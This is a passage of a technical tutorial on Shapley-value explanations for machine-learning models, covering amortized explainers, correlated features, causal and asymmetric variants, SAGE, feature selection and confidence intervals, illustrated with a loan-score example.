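They tested the method on images with 196 patches. The network's errors were similar to KernelSHAP's with 10,000 to 40,000 samples per image, although the network was trained on estimates that used about a tenth as many. They also compared the two approaches with equal total computation. KernelSHAP used 2,440 samples per image, while the network trained on estimates from 2,257 samples per image and used the remaining computation for training. The network was more accurate for data sets of 250 to 10,000 images. Its accuracy was similar to FastSHAP's for the same amount of computation. Anyone who has already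 run KernelSHAP on a whole data set can therefore improve the results with little extra computation by fitting a network to them.

Users can measure a trained explainer's error with the same mathematics. On new inputs, the average squared difference between the explainer's output and an unbiased estimate equals the explainer's squared error plus the estimate's variance. Suppose the explainer gives the job 14 points. The estimates of 10 and 20 differ from it by 4 and 6, so the average squared difference is 26. Subtracting their variance, 25, leaves 1, which is the square of the explainer's one-point error. In practice, users can calculate the average squared difference and the average variance from a few hundred inputs with two independent estimates each. Because the result is an average over inputs, an unusual applicant's explanation could still be much worse.

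### Tabular foundation models

A trained explainer normally works for only one model, so users have to train it again when the model changes. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN may reduce the need for retraining. TabPFN was pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic data sets. Given a table of training rows with their outcomes, it predicts the outcomes of new rows in one pass, without further training.

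*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses TabPFN to estimate coalition values. In one version, TabPFN predicts the output from only the features in a coalition. Each coalition is then a separate prediction task, which would be slow with a model that needed retraining each time. Another version gives TabPFN the full table and marks the absent features of the new row as missing. Neither version reduces the number of coalitions, so users still need to sample coalitions when there are many features.

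ShapPFN, introduced in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), produces the explanation together with the prediction. It keeps the core layers of a small version of TabPFN but replaces the final step with two parts. One outputs a base value shared by all the new rows, and the other outputs a contribution for each feature and class. The prediction is always the sum of the base value and the contributions, but that alone doesn't make the contributions Shapley values.

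*ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates feature importance without access to the model, which could help an outside auditor who has only a table of data. But two models can agree on every row of a table and behave differently elsewhere, and no method that uses only the table can tell them apart. Their interventional Shapley values may still differ, because those values depend on feature combinations that aren't in the table.

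### Choosing between the methods

The following table compares the main options for a neural network.

| Method | Set-up | Work per explanation | What users can learn about the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | choose background rows | one backward pass per row | nothing from the output itself; they must compare it with a sampling estimator |
| Expected gradients | choose background rows | one gradient per draw | sampling error, but not the gap from the Shapley value |
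| FastSHAP, ViT Shapley | train a surrogate and an explainer | one forward pass | average error, from a sample of unbiased estimates |
| Stochastic amortization | compute noisy estimates and train an explainer | one forward pass | average error, from a sample of unbiased estimates |
| KernelSHAP, permutation sampling | choose background rows | hundreds to over 100,000 coalition values | sampling error for each prediction |

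DeepSHAP suits a user who wants a quick look at a few predictions, and a trained explainer suits a service that must explain thousands a day. Only the sampling methods can show how far a particular prediction's attributions may be from the Shapley values, so a lender could use a trained explainer for routine cases and a sampling method when an applicant disputes a decision. Chen, Lundberg and Lee recommend DeepSHAP for debugging and for finding leads to investigate. They suggest that high-stakes decisions may call for slower methods with axiomatic guarantees or for models that people can interpret directly.

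## Shapley values when features are correlated

Suppose a model receives two yes/no features, x1 and x2, that always have the same value. It computes f = 100·x1 and ignores x2. Half of all people have (1,1) and half have (0,0). For a person with (1,1), the prediction is 100 and the average is 50, so there is a 50-point difference to divide between the two features. The correct split depends on the value function and, for some methods, on which feature causes the other.

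| Method | Causal assumption | Value with x1 known | Value with x2 known | x1 gets | x2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | none | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Conditional | none | 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Asymmetric | x1 causes x2 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Asymmetric | x2 causes x1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Causal | x1 causes x2 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Causal | x2 causes x1 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

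In every row, the value is 50 with neither feature known and 100 with both.

The interventional value function draws x1 from the data even when x2 is known, so knowing x2 leaves the expected output at 50. In either order, x1 adds 50 points and x2 adds nothing. Under the conditional value function, knowing either feature determines the other, so whichever enters first adds 50 points and the second adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 25. Asymmetric Shapley values use the same conditional value function but keep only the order in which the cause enters first, so the cause gets all 50.

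For causal Shapley values, a coalition's value is the model's expected output after somebody sets the coalition's features in the real world. Setting a feature changes the features it causes but not the features that cause it. If x1 causes x2, setting x2 to 1 leaves the distribution of x1 unchanged, and the game is the same as the interventional one. If x2 causes x1, setting x2 to 1 also makes x1 equal to 1, and the game is the same as the conditional one.

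### Estimating conditional values

Under the conditional value function, a feature the model doesn't use gets more credit as its correlation with a used feature rises. Suppose f = x1, and both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ. Learning that x2 is 1 raises the expected value of x1 from 0 to ρ. At the input (1,1), x2 therefore adds ρ if it enters first and nothing if it enters second, so its Shapley value is the average, ρ/2. This is 10% of the total when ρ is 0.2 and 45% when ρ is 0.9.

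Weak correlations add up when there are many features. For example, a model might use only one of 50 features, with a correlation of 0.2 between every pair. If every feature has a value of 1, the used feature gets 22% of the total attribution and the other 49 get about 1.6% each.

To compute conditional values, an analyst needs the distribution of the absent features given the known ones, for every coalition. One way to estimate these values is to average the model's predictions over the data rows that match the known features. But if no other row shares any of the applicant's exact values, only the applicant's own row matches. The first feature to enter then gets the whole difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction, and averaging over orders gives every feature an equal share, regardless of the model. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that even a tiny amount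 of noise in the data can cause this. Counting nearby rows as matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how close a row must be to count.

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) adds several estimators to KernelSHAP. One assumes that the features are jointly normal, which gives a formula for every conditional distribution. Another weights the training rows by how close they are to the applicant on the known features. This works well when few features are known, but hardly any rows are close on many features at once. A combined version therefore uses the weighted rows for coalitions of up to three features and the normal formula for larger ones.

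They tested the estimators on simulated data, where they could closely approximate the true conditional values. With ten skewed features and a boosted-tree model, the average error per attribution was 1.18 for both ordinary KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, 0.38 for the normal formula and 0.20 for the combined version. Because these errors are measured against the conditional values, they show which estimator to use for those values, but not whether conditional values are the right choice.

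*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) calls the same quantities on-manifold values, because the calculation considers only inputs that could occur. The paper estimates these values with neural networks, which can handle more complex data such as images. One method trains a generative network to fill in the absent features, and this network works for every model that uses the same data. The other method trains a surrogate for one model, as FastSHAP does.

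For a survey of drug use with ten yes/no features, counting matching rows directly showed that the lowest possible squared error was 0.0436. The surrogate reached 0.0441 and the generative network 0.0536. The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations.

Conditional values are most useful for learning about the data. If a model's probabilities are correct, the value of coalition S is the true probability of the outcome given the features in S, regardless of the model's formula. Frye and colleagues checked this on the drug survey by training a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 coalitions. Each feature's average contribution to accuracy across those forests agreed with its average conditional value in a single forest trained on all ten features.

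### Asymmetric and causal values

Asymmetric values replace the equal weighting of orders with weights w that add up to 1:

φᵢ = Σ over all orders of w(order) · ( v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) )

The analyst supplies an estimate of the conditional distributions and whatever is known of the causal order, even if only a single cause is known. Putting causes before effects favours root causes, while the reverse order favours immediate causes.

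In one test, *Asymmetric Shapley values* explains a neural network that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. It uses only orderings in which age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features, which include education and marital status. Averaged over people, sex has a fairly small symmetric Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it gets credit for the information it carries about marital status, occupation and working hours.

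A causal assumption can change asymmetric values even when the assumed link has no strength. In the loan-score example, the job and the payment record are independent, yet making the job enter first changed their attributions from 15 and 15 to 10 and 20. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, give a similar example and propose to keep all the orders and change the value function instead:

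v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The do-operator, from Judea Pearl's theory of causality, means that somebody sets the features to these values instead of observing them. In the loan example, setting one feature doesn't affect the others, so the causal values stay at 15, 15 and 10.

The causal version also handles hidden common causes. If a third factor makes x1 and x2 equal in the copied-feature example, neither should enter first, so the asymmetric values are 25 and 25. Setting x2 by hand wouldn't change x1, so the causal values are 50 and 0. The analyst has to supply a partial causal order and state whether any remaining correlations come from common causes or from features that influence each other. Computing causal values takes about as long as computing conditional values.

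Heskes and colleagues split each causal Shapley value into a direct effect, which the feature has as an input to the model, and an indirect effect, which it has by changing other features. Interventional Shapley values contain only direct effects. When x2 causes x1 in the copied-feature example, the 25 points for x1 are all direct and the 25 for x2 are all indirect.

Interventional and causal Shapley values differ for a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13°C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals, respectively. The interventional values were nearly the same for both days and mostly credited temperature. The causal values also credited the season, and they differed between the days because 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Heskes and colleagues leave it to user studies to determine whether people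 find such explanations more useful.

### do-Shapley values

Jung and colleagues introduced do-Shapley values in 2022. They replace the model's prediction with an outcome Y in a causal model:

v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Witter and colleagues treat "causal Shapley value" as another name for the do-Shapley value. The two are equal when Y is the model's prediction, but they can differ when Y is a real event. For example, if a weather model relies on a barometer, moving the needle by hand changes the forecast but not the weather, so the barometer's do-Shapley value for rain is zero.

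The exact algorithm of February 2026, described earlier, needs a complete causal graph to find the groups of coalitions that share a value. In a causal chain of ten features, only the coalition member nearest the outcome matters, so the 1,024 coalitions have 11 different values. The algorithm starts with all the features and finds those with a path to the outcome that no other member blocks. It removes each of these separately and repeats the process on each smaller set. In the chain, it removes the last feature, then the one before it, and so on, visiting one coalition from each group.

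If there are too many groups, a related estimator evaluates a fixed number of coalitions from different groups. Its error falls to zero if those coalitions cover all the groups.

A causal graph and a data set don't always determine the effect of an intervention, because a hidden factor may influence both a feature and the outcome. Witter and colleagues proved that if the graph and data determine the effect of setting each feature alone, they also determine the effect of setting any coalition of features. With 20 features, an analyst can therefore make 20 checks before training the causal model instead of up to about a million while calculating the Shapley values.

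| Values | Value of coalition S | What the analyst supplies | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | E[f(x_S, X_R)] | background rows | finding which inputs a program uses |
| Conditional or on-manifold | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | an estimate of the joint distribution | finding what each feature reveals |
| Asymmetric | usually the conditional value, with unequal weights on orders | the same estimate and a partial causal order | crediting root causes when the time order is clear |
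| Causal | E[f(X) given do(X_S = x_S)] | the same, plus the source of any unordered correlations | tracing how real changes reach a prediction |
| do-Shapley | E[Y given do(X_S = x_S)] | a causal graph and a model of the outcome | measuring effects on a real outcome |

### The model or the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the interventional version is the correct causal reading of a model. They distinguish a person's actual feature from the number entered into the program. The entered numbers cause the output, and changing one leaves the others unchanged. The expected output after such a change is exactly the interventional value function, regardless of the causal relations in the outside world. In their version of the copied-feature example, conditional values give credit to an input that has no effect on the program's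 output. In their view, replacing KernelSHAP's interventional approximation with better conditional estimates therefore makes the method worse.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. The model used only 3 of its 10 features, but the other 7 also received nonzero conditional values. They warn that an analyst checking for discrimination could wrongly conclude that a model uses a feature it ignores.

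Critics of the interventional version object that it runs the model on impossible inputs. In the copied-feature example, it uses (1,0) and (0,1), which never occur. The following models all give 0 for (0,0) and 100 for (1,1), so their predictions are the same for every real person.

| Model | Interventional values for (1,1) | Conditional values for (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100·x1 | 50, 0 | 25, 25 |
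| 100·x2 | 0, 50 | 25, 25 |
| 50·x1 + 50·x2 | 25, 25 | 25, 25 |
| 1,100·x1 − 1,000·x2 | 550, −500 | 25, 25 |

The interventional values describe each formula correctly, but the differences between the formulas never affect anybody, so the last row would alarm a user for no practical reason.

Frye and colleagues showed that developers can exploit this. They retrained an income model with a penalty for changing its output when only the sex field changed. The new model made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. Its average interventional value for sex fell to zero, while its conditional values stayed similar to the original model's.

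They also tested both versions on an outlier detector with 20 features. In normal cases, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden yes/no variable. In outliers, the first five features indicated the opposite of the rest, so a correct explanation should rank those five highest. The interventional explanation failed to do this for a quarter of outliers with little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional explanation failed far less often.

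Mixing features from two normal cases often produces a real outlier, and the detector correctly flagged many of these mixtures in this test. The interventional calculation therefore compared each outlier with a reference group full of outliers, and that comparison can't explain why a case is unusual.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the application. For a lender explaining its own model, they recommend interventional values. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans and moved each applicant's features to the average, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model of the log-odds, a feature's interventional value equals the change that moving it to the average would undo.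 The test also held all the other features fixed, which real applicants often can't do, since somebody who borrows less will usually have smaller repayments too.

For biological research, Chen and colleagues recommend conditional values. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. They found more of the 40 genes when they ranked by conditional value than when they ranked by interventional value. When they used an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated genes, the interventional values also spread credit across those genes. Researchers can therefore get some of the benefit of conditional values by changing the model.

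Chen and colleagues' answer resolves much of the dispute, including the disagreement about discrimination. If sex has an interventional value of zero for every applicant, the model probably doesn't use the sex field. A nonzero conditional value means a person's sex helps predict the model's output, perhaps through its correlation with other features. An auditor may need to know both, and can check the second more simply by comparing predictions for men and women. But choosing between model and data doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what would happen after a real change, such as finding a steady job. Answering that requires causal assumptions, which neither interventional nor conditional values include.

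### A simulation by Bank of England staff

In a June 2026 post, *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino reported a simulation that suggests even mild correlation between features makes SHAP unreliable. They generated data sets with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one version, while in the other the median absolute correlation between pairs was about 0.20 and a few pairs were much more strongly correlated.

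They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a boosted-tree model and a neural network, and ranked the features with SHAP and three other methods. They then compared the top ten features with the true ranking, using a coefficient that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Across 500 runs, agreement was close to 1 with independent features. With correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative agreement. Features among the three most important sometimes dropped out of the top ten.

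The "true" ranking came from the weights that generated the data, so the test doesn't separate errors in the explanations from differences between the model and the data generator. Suppose the generator uses 100·x1 and the trained model learns 100·x2, where x2 is a copy of x1. The model predicts perfectly, and SHAP correctly attributes its predictions to x2, but the test would count this explanation as wrong.

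In linear regression, a feature's interventional SHAP value is its fitted weight times its distance from its average, however correlated the features are. If all features have the same distribution, ranking them by average absolute SHAP value is the same as ranking them by the absolute size of their fitted weights. Any disagreement between this ranking and the generator's must then come from errors in the fitted weights.

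With 50,000 rows, such errors should usually be small. For a feature with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of its weight is only about 1.4% of the noise's standard deviation, even if the other features explain 90% of the feature's variance. A large drop in agreement for linear regression would therefore point to very noisy outcomes, near-duplicate features, features with different spreads or a different version of SHAP. Cickovic and Serafino don't report the noise level, the spreads or the version, so we can't tell from their results which of these mattered.

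The simulation is still good evidence against treating a SHAP ranking as a list of what drives an outcome in the world, as many analysts do. The ranking was often wrong at ordinary levels of correlation, even though the outcome was a simple weighted sum. The simulation doesn't support the stronger conclusion that SHAP fails to identify what drives a model's behaviour. To test that, the researchers would have to compare the SHAP values with the trained model's own weights or with exact values computed from that model. Switching to conditional values wouldn't necessarily improve the agreement either, because by design they give credit to features with no weight.

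### Grouping correlated features

Cickovic and Serafino recommend grouping related features, such as those describing credit behaviour, and reporting one attribution per group. In the copied-feature example, grouping removes the disagreement because the pair gets 50 points under every method. The pair also gets 50 points for the model 1,100·x1 − 1,000·x2, where the separate interventional values were 550 and −500.

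An analyst can compute an attribution for each feature and add them up within each group, as Aas and colleagues do, or treat each group as one player, as in *groupShapley* (2021). The two approaches can give different results. Suppose we add a copy of the job feature to the loan-score example and use conditional values. The payment record gets 10 points on its own and another 10 if either job feature enters before it, which happens in two-thirds of orders. Its attribution rises from 15 to 16.7, and the two job features get 6.7 each, or 13.3 together. If we treat the two job features as one player, that player and the payment record get 15 each, as before.

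Kumar and colleagues argued against conditional values because of this effect of redundant features: two audits of the same model could give different results just because they listed different features. Chen and colleagues saw the effect in a model of mortality that used age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. Adding body mass index, which the model didn't use, to the explanation lowered the importance of the other features. Treating each group of features as a single player prevents this when the added feature is a copy of one already in the group.

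Treating each group of features as a single player also prevents impossible combinations of values within a group, as long as the software always takes the group's values from the same row. It greatly reduces the number of coalitions, too. Aas and colleagues sorted the 28 features of a mortgage-default model into 12 groups, and using those groups as players would cut the number from 268 million to 4,096.

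Grouping doesn't remove the need to choose a value function if the groups are correlated with each other. In the mortgage example, Aas and colleagues added up the Shapley values within each group, and the results still depended heavily on the method. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their conditional estimates lowered it most under ordinary KernelSHAP. The same problem arises in data like Cickovic and Serafino's, where many weak correlations connect most of the features and no set of small groups would separate them.

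Choosing the groups takes judgement. Aas and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each pair of features and used a standard clustering algorithm to group the strongly correlated ones. They recommend doing this once for the whole data set, so that explanations for different people use the same groups. But pairwise correlations can miss an exact relationship. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, x1 and x2 are independent and normally distributed around zero, and x3 is their product. Together, x1 and x2 determine x3 completely, but neither is correlated with it. The clustering algorithm wouldn't group all three, although an analyst who knows how the features were built would.

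Grouping features also hides detail, because a group's attribution of zero could mean that none of its features matter or that one adds 20 points and another subtracts 20. A lender could report the group totals and then the interventional values within each group, with a warning that correlated features can have large values that cancel out. If an applicant needs to know which feature to change, the lender would do better to rerun the model with realistic changes to all the features that would move together.

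## From single predictions to global importance

A lender reviewing its model before launch wants to know which features matter across all applicants. The usual measure is the mean absolute SHAP value. We explain every row of a data set, drop the signs of each feature's SHAP values and average them:

Iⱼ = (1/m) · Σ over all m rows of |φⱼ|

In the loan-score example, the attribution for savings is 10 points if the applicant has them and −10 otherwise. The attributions for the job and the payment record each depend on both of those features. Each row below covers two of the eight possible applicants, one with savings and one without.

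| Steady job | Clean payment record | Job gets | Payment record gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 15 | 15 |
| yes | no | 5 | −15 |
| no | yes | −15 | 5 |
| no | no | −5 | −5 |

The mean absolute SHAP value is 10 for all three features, a three-way tie.

For tree models, an older alternative to this measure is gain, which adds up how much each feature's splits reduce the error. Lundberg and colleagues showed in 2018 that gain can rank features wrongly. Their Model B, from the section on axioms, outputs 90 for a fever and a cough together and 10 for a cough alone. The cough matters more, but its gain is 625 and the fever's is 800, because the tree splits on the cough first. The mean absolute SHAP values are 25 for the cough and 20 for the fever.

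### Summary and dependence plots

A bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values doesn't show the direction of each effect. A summary plot shows it by giving each feature a horizontal line with one dot per person. The dot's position is the person's SHAP value for the feature, and its colour runs from blue for low feature values to red for high ones. Dots pile up where many people have similar SHAP values. For the loan applicants, the job feature's line would have red dots at 5 and 15 and blue dots at −5 and −15.

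Averaging also hides rare, large effects. Suppose the lender includes in its model a bankruptcy flag that subtracts 50 points for one applicant in 100, and another feature that adds 2 points for half of them. The flag's SHAP value is −49.5 for applicants who have it and 0.5 for everyone else, so its mean absolute value is 0.99, compared with 1 for the other feature. The two bars would look the same, but the summary plot would show a small group of dots far to the left for the flag.

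In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) trained a model of death risk on 14,407 Americans and found that many medical measurements had little effect on most people's predictions but a large effect on a few. These large effects always increased the predicted risk, since an extreme measurement can raise the risk of death a lot but rarely lowers it much.

Interactions are easier to see in a dependence plot, which covers one feature at a time. Each dot is a person, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. If the feature doesn't interact with other features, everyone with the same feature value has the same interventional SHAP value, so vertical spread is a sign of interactions. In the loan example, savings would produce two points and the job would produce four. Colouring the dots by payment record would show that it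 causes the job's spread. In the death-risk model, a systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones.

### SAGE

SHAP values depend on the model's predictions but not on whether those predictions are right. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which gives features credit for making predictions more accurate. It uses a single game for the whole data set, with the value function

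v(S) = E[ ℓ(f_∅, Y) ] − E[ ℓ(f_S(X_S), Y) ]

Here Y is the true outcome, and the loss ℓ is a penalty for wrong predictions, such as squared error. The average prediction is f_∅, and f_S(X_S) is the model's expected output given the features in S. A coalition's value is therefore how much its features reduce the average loss, compared with predicting f_∅ for every case.

Covert and colleagues estimate the Shapley values of this game with permutation sampling. For each random order of the features, the algorithm draws a new row with its true outcome. It starts from the loss of the average prediction and adds the features one at a time. After each addition, it fills in the absent features from several background rows, averages the model's outputs and calculates the loss of that average. The fall in the loss is that feature's contribution.

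The definition uses the conditional value function, but filling in absent features from background rows gives the interventional version.

By additivity, a feature's SAGE value is also the average of its SHAP values for the loss on each row. Computing those values separately is wasteful because each one has to be accurate before averaging. Covert and colleagues found that this approach took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations as their algorithm, which needs only the final average to be accurate.

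### The loan score under SAGE

Suppose each applicant's true outcome equals the model's score. Predicting the average score, 30, for everyone would then give a mean squared error of 400.

| Known features | Mean squared error | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 400 | 0 |
| any one feature | 300 | 100 |
| job, payment record | 100 | 300 |
| job, savings | 200 | 200 |
| payment record, savings | 200 | 200 |
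| all three | 0 | 400 |

The job reduces the error by 100 if it enters before the payment record and by 200 if it enters after. Its SAGE value is therefore 150, and so is the payment record's. Savings always reduce the error by 100.

Mean absolute SHAP ranks the three features equally because the job's values of 5 and 15 average 10. Squared error gives more weight to large differences, and the squares of 5 and 15 average 125, compared with 100 for savings. SAGE gives the job another 25 points because it divides the interaction between the job and the payment record differently. The interaction moves every score up or down by 10 points, which accounts for 100 of the 400 points of squared error. SAGE gives each of the two features half of that 100, or 50, while SHAP gives each half of the 10-point movement, or 5, which is only 25 when squared.

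The ranking also depends on the loss. If we use absolute error instead of squared error, all three SAGE values are 5, so the features tie again.

The sampling algorithm needs enough background rows for each coalition, because noise in the averaged output adds to the squared error. With only one background row per coalition, the estimates would converge to 167, 167 and 67, no matter how many times we repeated the procedure.

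### Shapley effects

When the outcome is the model's own output and the loss is squared error, SAGE values are the same as Shapley effects, which divide the variance of a function's output among its inputs. The value of a coalition is then the variance that its features explain:

v(S) = Var( E[ f(X) | X_S ] )

Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, restate a theorem that Owen published in 2014. If the features are independent, the variance splits into components for single features and for interactions, and the Shapley effect divides each component equally among the features involved. The variance of the loan score has four components of 100 each, for the job, the payment record, their interaction and savings. The job and the payment record each get half of the interaction component, so the Shapley effects are again 150, 150 and 100.

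Each Shapley effect lies between two older measures called Sobol' indices. For the job, these are the 100 points of variance it explains alone and the 200 that remain when only the job is unknown. Shapley effects are never negative, even when inputs are correlated, and they add up to the total variance. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) therefore describes them as convenient to read as percentages. In this example, they are 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%.

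### Models that have fitted noise

Now suppose the lender trained the model on too few cases, and the outcomes have nothing to do with any of the features. The formula is the same, so the mean absolute SHAP values are still 10, 10 and 10. The SAGE values on new applicants are very different. Because the outcome Y is independent of the features,

E[ (Y − f_S)² ] = Var(Y) + Var(f_S) + (E[Y] − E[f])²

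Only the middle term depends on the coalition, so v(S) = −Var(f_S). The SAGE values are −150, −150 and −100, since every feature makes the predictions worse. No feature can have a positive value here, because learning more features never reduces the variance of f_S.

This check works only on data the lender didn't use for training. An overfitted model makes small errors on its training rows, so its features would have positive SAGE values there.

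Covert and colleagues tested whether SAGE values reflect useful information by retraining models on thousands of random subsets of features. They measured how well a subset's total importance predicted the new model's performance. On a bank-marketing data set, the correlation was 0.994 for SAGE and 0.992 for permutation importance, which shuffles one feature at a time. The two methods' correlations were similarly close on data about bike rentals and credit. SAGE therefore had little advantage over permutation importance on this test, which didn't include mean absolute SHAP.

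### Monitoring a model's loss

Explaining the loss can also help developers find faults in a model already in use. Lundberg and colleagues tried this with a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take, using 2,185 features and records of 147,000 procedures. They trained it on the first year of data, simulated its use over the next three years, and plotted each feature's SHAP values for the loss over time. A positive value means the feature increased the loss.

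They introduced one fault themselves by swapping the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 after about two-thirds of the records. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the plot for room 6 clearly showed when it happened.

The plots also revealed two problems that the researchers had not introduced on purpose. A spike in the loss for the general-anaesthesia feature led them to a temporary configuration fault in the electronic medical records. The feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, reduced the error at first but gradually began to increase it, because new technology and staffing had changed how long treatment for the disorder took.

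The method needs the true outcomes, which a hospital has within hours but a lender may wait years for. Some of the 2,185 plots will probably move by chance, so a team watching them needs a strict threshold for alarms. The atrial-fibrillation trend, with a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, would pass almost any threshold.

### Choosing features

Analysts often use global Shapley scores to decide which features to keep, but a feature can carry a lot of information and still be redundant. In an example from *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026), X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and X3 influences the outcome, with fresh noise added at each step. Once X3 is known, X1 and X2 add no information about the outcome. Yet the Shapley shares of the explained variance are 11% for X1, 28% for X2 and 61% for X3, so an analyst who kept every feature above 10% would keep all three.

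*Shapley values for feature selection* (2021) uses simple invented examples to argue that the axioms themselves can work against the goals of feature selection. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) extends the objection to scientific discovery, where a researcher may take an irrelevant variable's nonzero score as evidence that the variable matters.

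In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend a version of a simpler measure called LOCO, for "leave out covariates". LOCO is the increase in prediction error when the analyst removes a feature and refits the model. In the loan example it is 200 for the job, 200 for the payment record and 100 for savings. With squared error, the Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO scores over all the smaller models. Verdinelli and Wasserman question the relevance of those models, since most of them predict badly. Computing this average can also require refitting thousands of models.

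LOCO scores have a clear meaning only for removing one feature at a time. If two features are copies of each other, both get a LOCO score of zero, but removing both could lose essential information. Shapley scores would show that the pair matters but not that one copy is enough. An analyst can learn both facts by removing the feature with the lowest LOCO score, refitting the model and recalculating the scores before removing another.

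Zheng and Raskutti keep the Shapley framework but replace the average contribution with the smallest one. In the chain, the smallest contributions are 0, 0 and 1, which correctly selects only X3. The method assumes that a feature that adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. This assumption fails if the outcome is 1 exactly when two independent coin tosses differ. Neither toss helps alone, so both get a minimum of zero, although together they determine the outcome. Zheng and Raskutti's tests control the false positive rate only when the assumption holds.

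### Confidence intervals

For a fixed model, the uncertainty of a mean absolute SHAP value is easy to calculate. The job's absolute SHAP value is 5 or 15, so its average over 100 random applicants has a standard error of 0.5. But scientists usually want the SHAP values of the population's true average outcome for each combination of features, which a fitted model only approximates.

Errors in the fitted model don't cancel out when we average absolute SHAP values. Suppose a feature has no real effect, but its SHAP values in the fitted model are 2 for half of the people and −2 for the rest. Its mean absolute value is 2 instead of zero. Sampling error in the SHAP estimates also inflates the mean. If a feature's true SHAP value is zero for everybody and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard error of 1, its mean absolute value will be about 0.8.

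In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) provide what they describe as the first confidence intervals for the population's mean absolute and mean squared SHAP values. To cancel the main effect of the model's errors, they add correction terms based partly on the gaps between predictions and outcomes. Standard theory can't handle the absolute value's sharp corner at zero, so they replace the absolute value with a smooth curve that gets closer to it as the sample grows. The intervals are valid only for large samples, and only if every mixture of known and background values could occur in real data, which rules out features that are exact copies of each other.

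Verdinelli and Wasserman describe a further problem for measures based on squared error, including LOCO and Shapley effects. When a feature's true importance is zero, the estimate no longer follows a normal distribution, so the usual confidence interval can fail just when an analyst wants to test whether the feature matters. They widen the interval by an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of rows. This keeps the interval valid but makes weak features harder to detect.

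## Whether Shapley values answer the questions people ask

Suppose an applicant with savings, no steady job and a missed payment asks why the lender refused the loan. In the loan-score example, this applicant is (0,0,1) and scores 30, and the lender approves scores of at least 50. The question could mean at least four things.

| Question | Answer for this applicant |
|---|---|
| How far did each feature move the score from the average? | job −5, payment record −5, savings +10 |
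| What would change the decision? | a steady job and a clean record together; either one alone adds nothing |
| Which facts are enough for a refusal? | the lack of a job, or the missed payment |
| What causes the outcome in the world? | whatever makes borrowers repay or default, which the formula doesn't contain |

SHAP values only divide the difference between a score and the average score among the features. This applicant's score equals the average, 30, so the three values add up to zero.

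A job alone would leave the score at 30, though someone who saw −5 for the job might expect it to raise the score. The job's attribution would rise from −5 to 5, but the payment record's would fall from −5 to −15. A job and a clean record together would add 40 points. Savings have the largest SHAP value of the three features but make no difference to the decision, because everybody with both of the other features reaches 50 and nobody else does.

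### The mathematical objections

Kumar and colleagues argue broadly against using Shapley values to measure feature importance. They begin with the dilemma over the value function, described in the section on correlated features: conditional values depend on which redundant features the analyst lists, and interventional values depend on inputs that never occur. To illustrate the second problem, they cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real inputs but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP creates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

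Their objection to the equal split of products, covered in the section on axioms, applies even when features are independent. But the split depends on the features' averages. For f = x1·x2 at the input (3, 100), each feature gets 150 if both average zero, but they get 101 and 198 if both average 1. In both cases the attributions are a poor guide to the effect of changing a feature, because adding 1 to the first raises the output by 100, while adding 1 to the second raises it by only 3.

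Adding causal knowledge is one way to deal with redundant features. If a lender lists the job feature twice, asymmetric Shapley values can treat the copy as an effect of the original and give it zero. But the copy can still change the other attributions if every permitted order has equal weight, although Kumar and colleagues write that they return to what they were without it. For the applicant with all three features, the permitted orders are job–copy–record, job–record–copy and record–job–copy. The record follows the job in two of the three, so it gets 16.7 points and the job gets 13.3, whereas each gets 15 without the copy. This correction supports Kumar and colleagues' wider objection to relying on causal assumptions.

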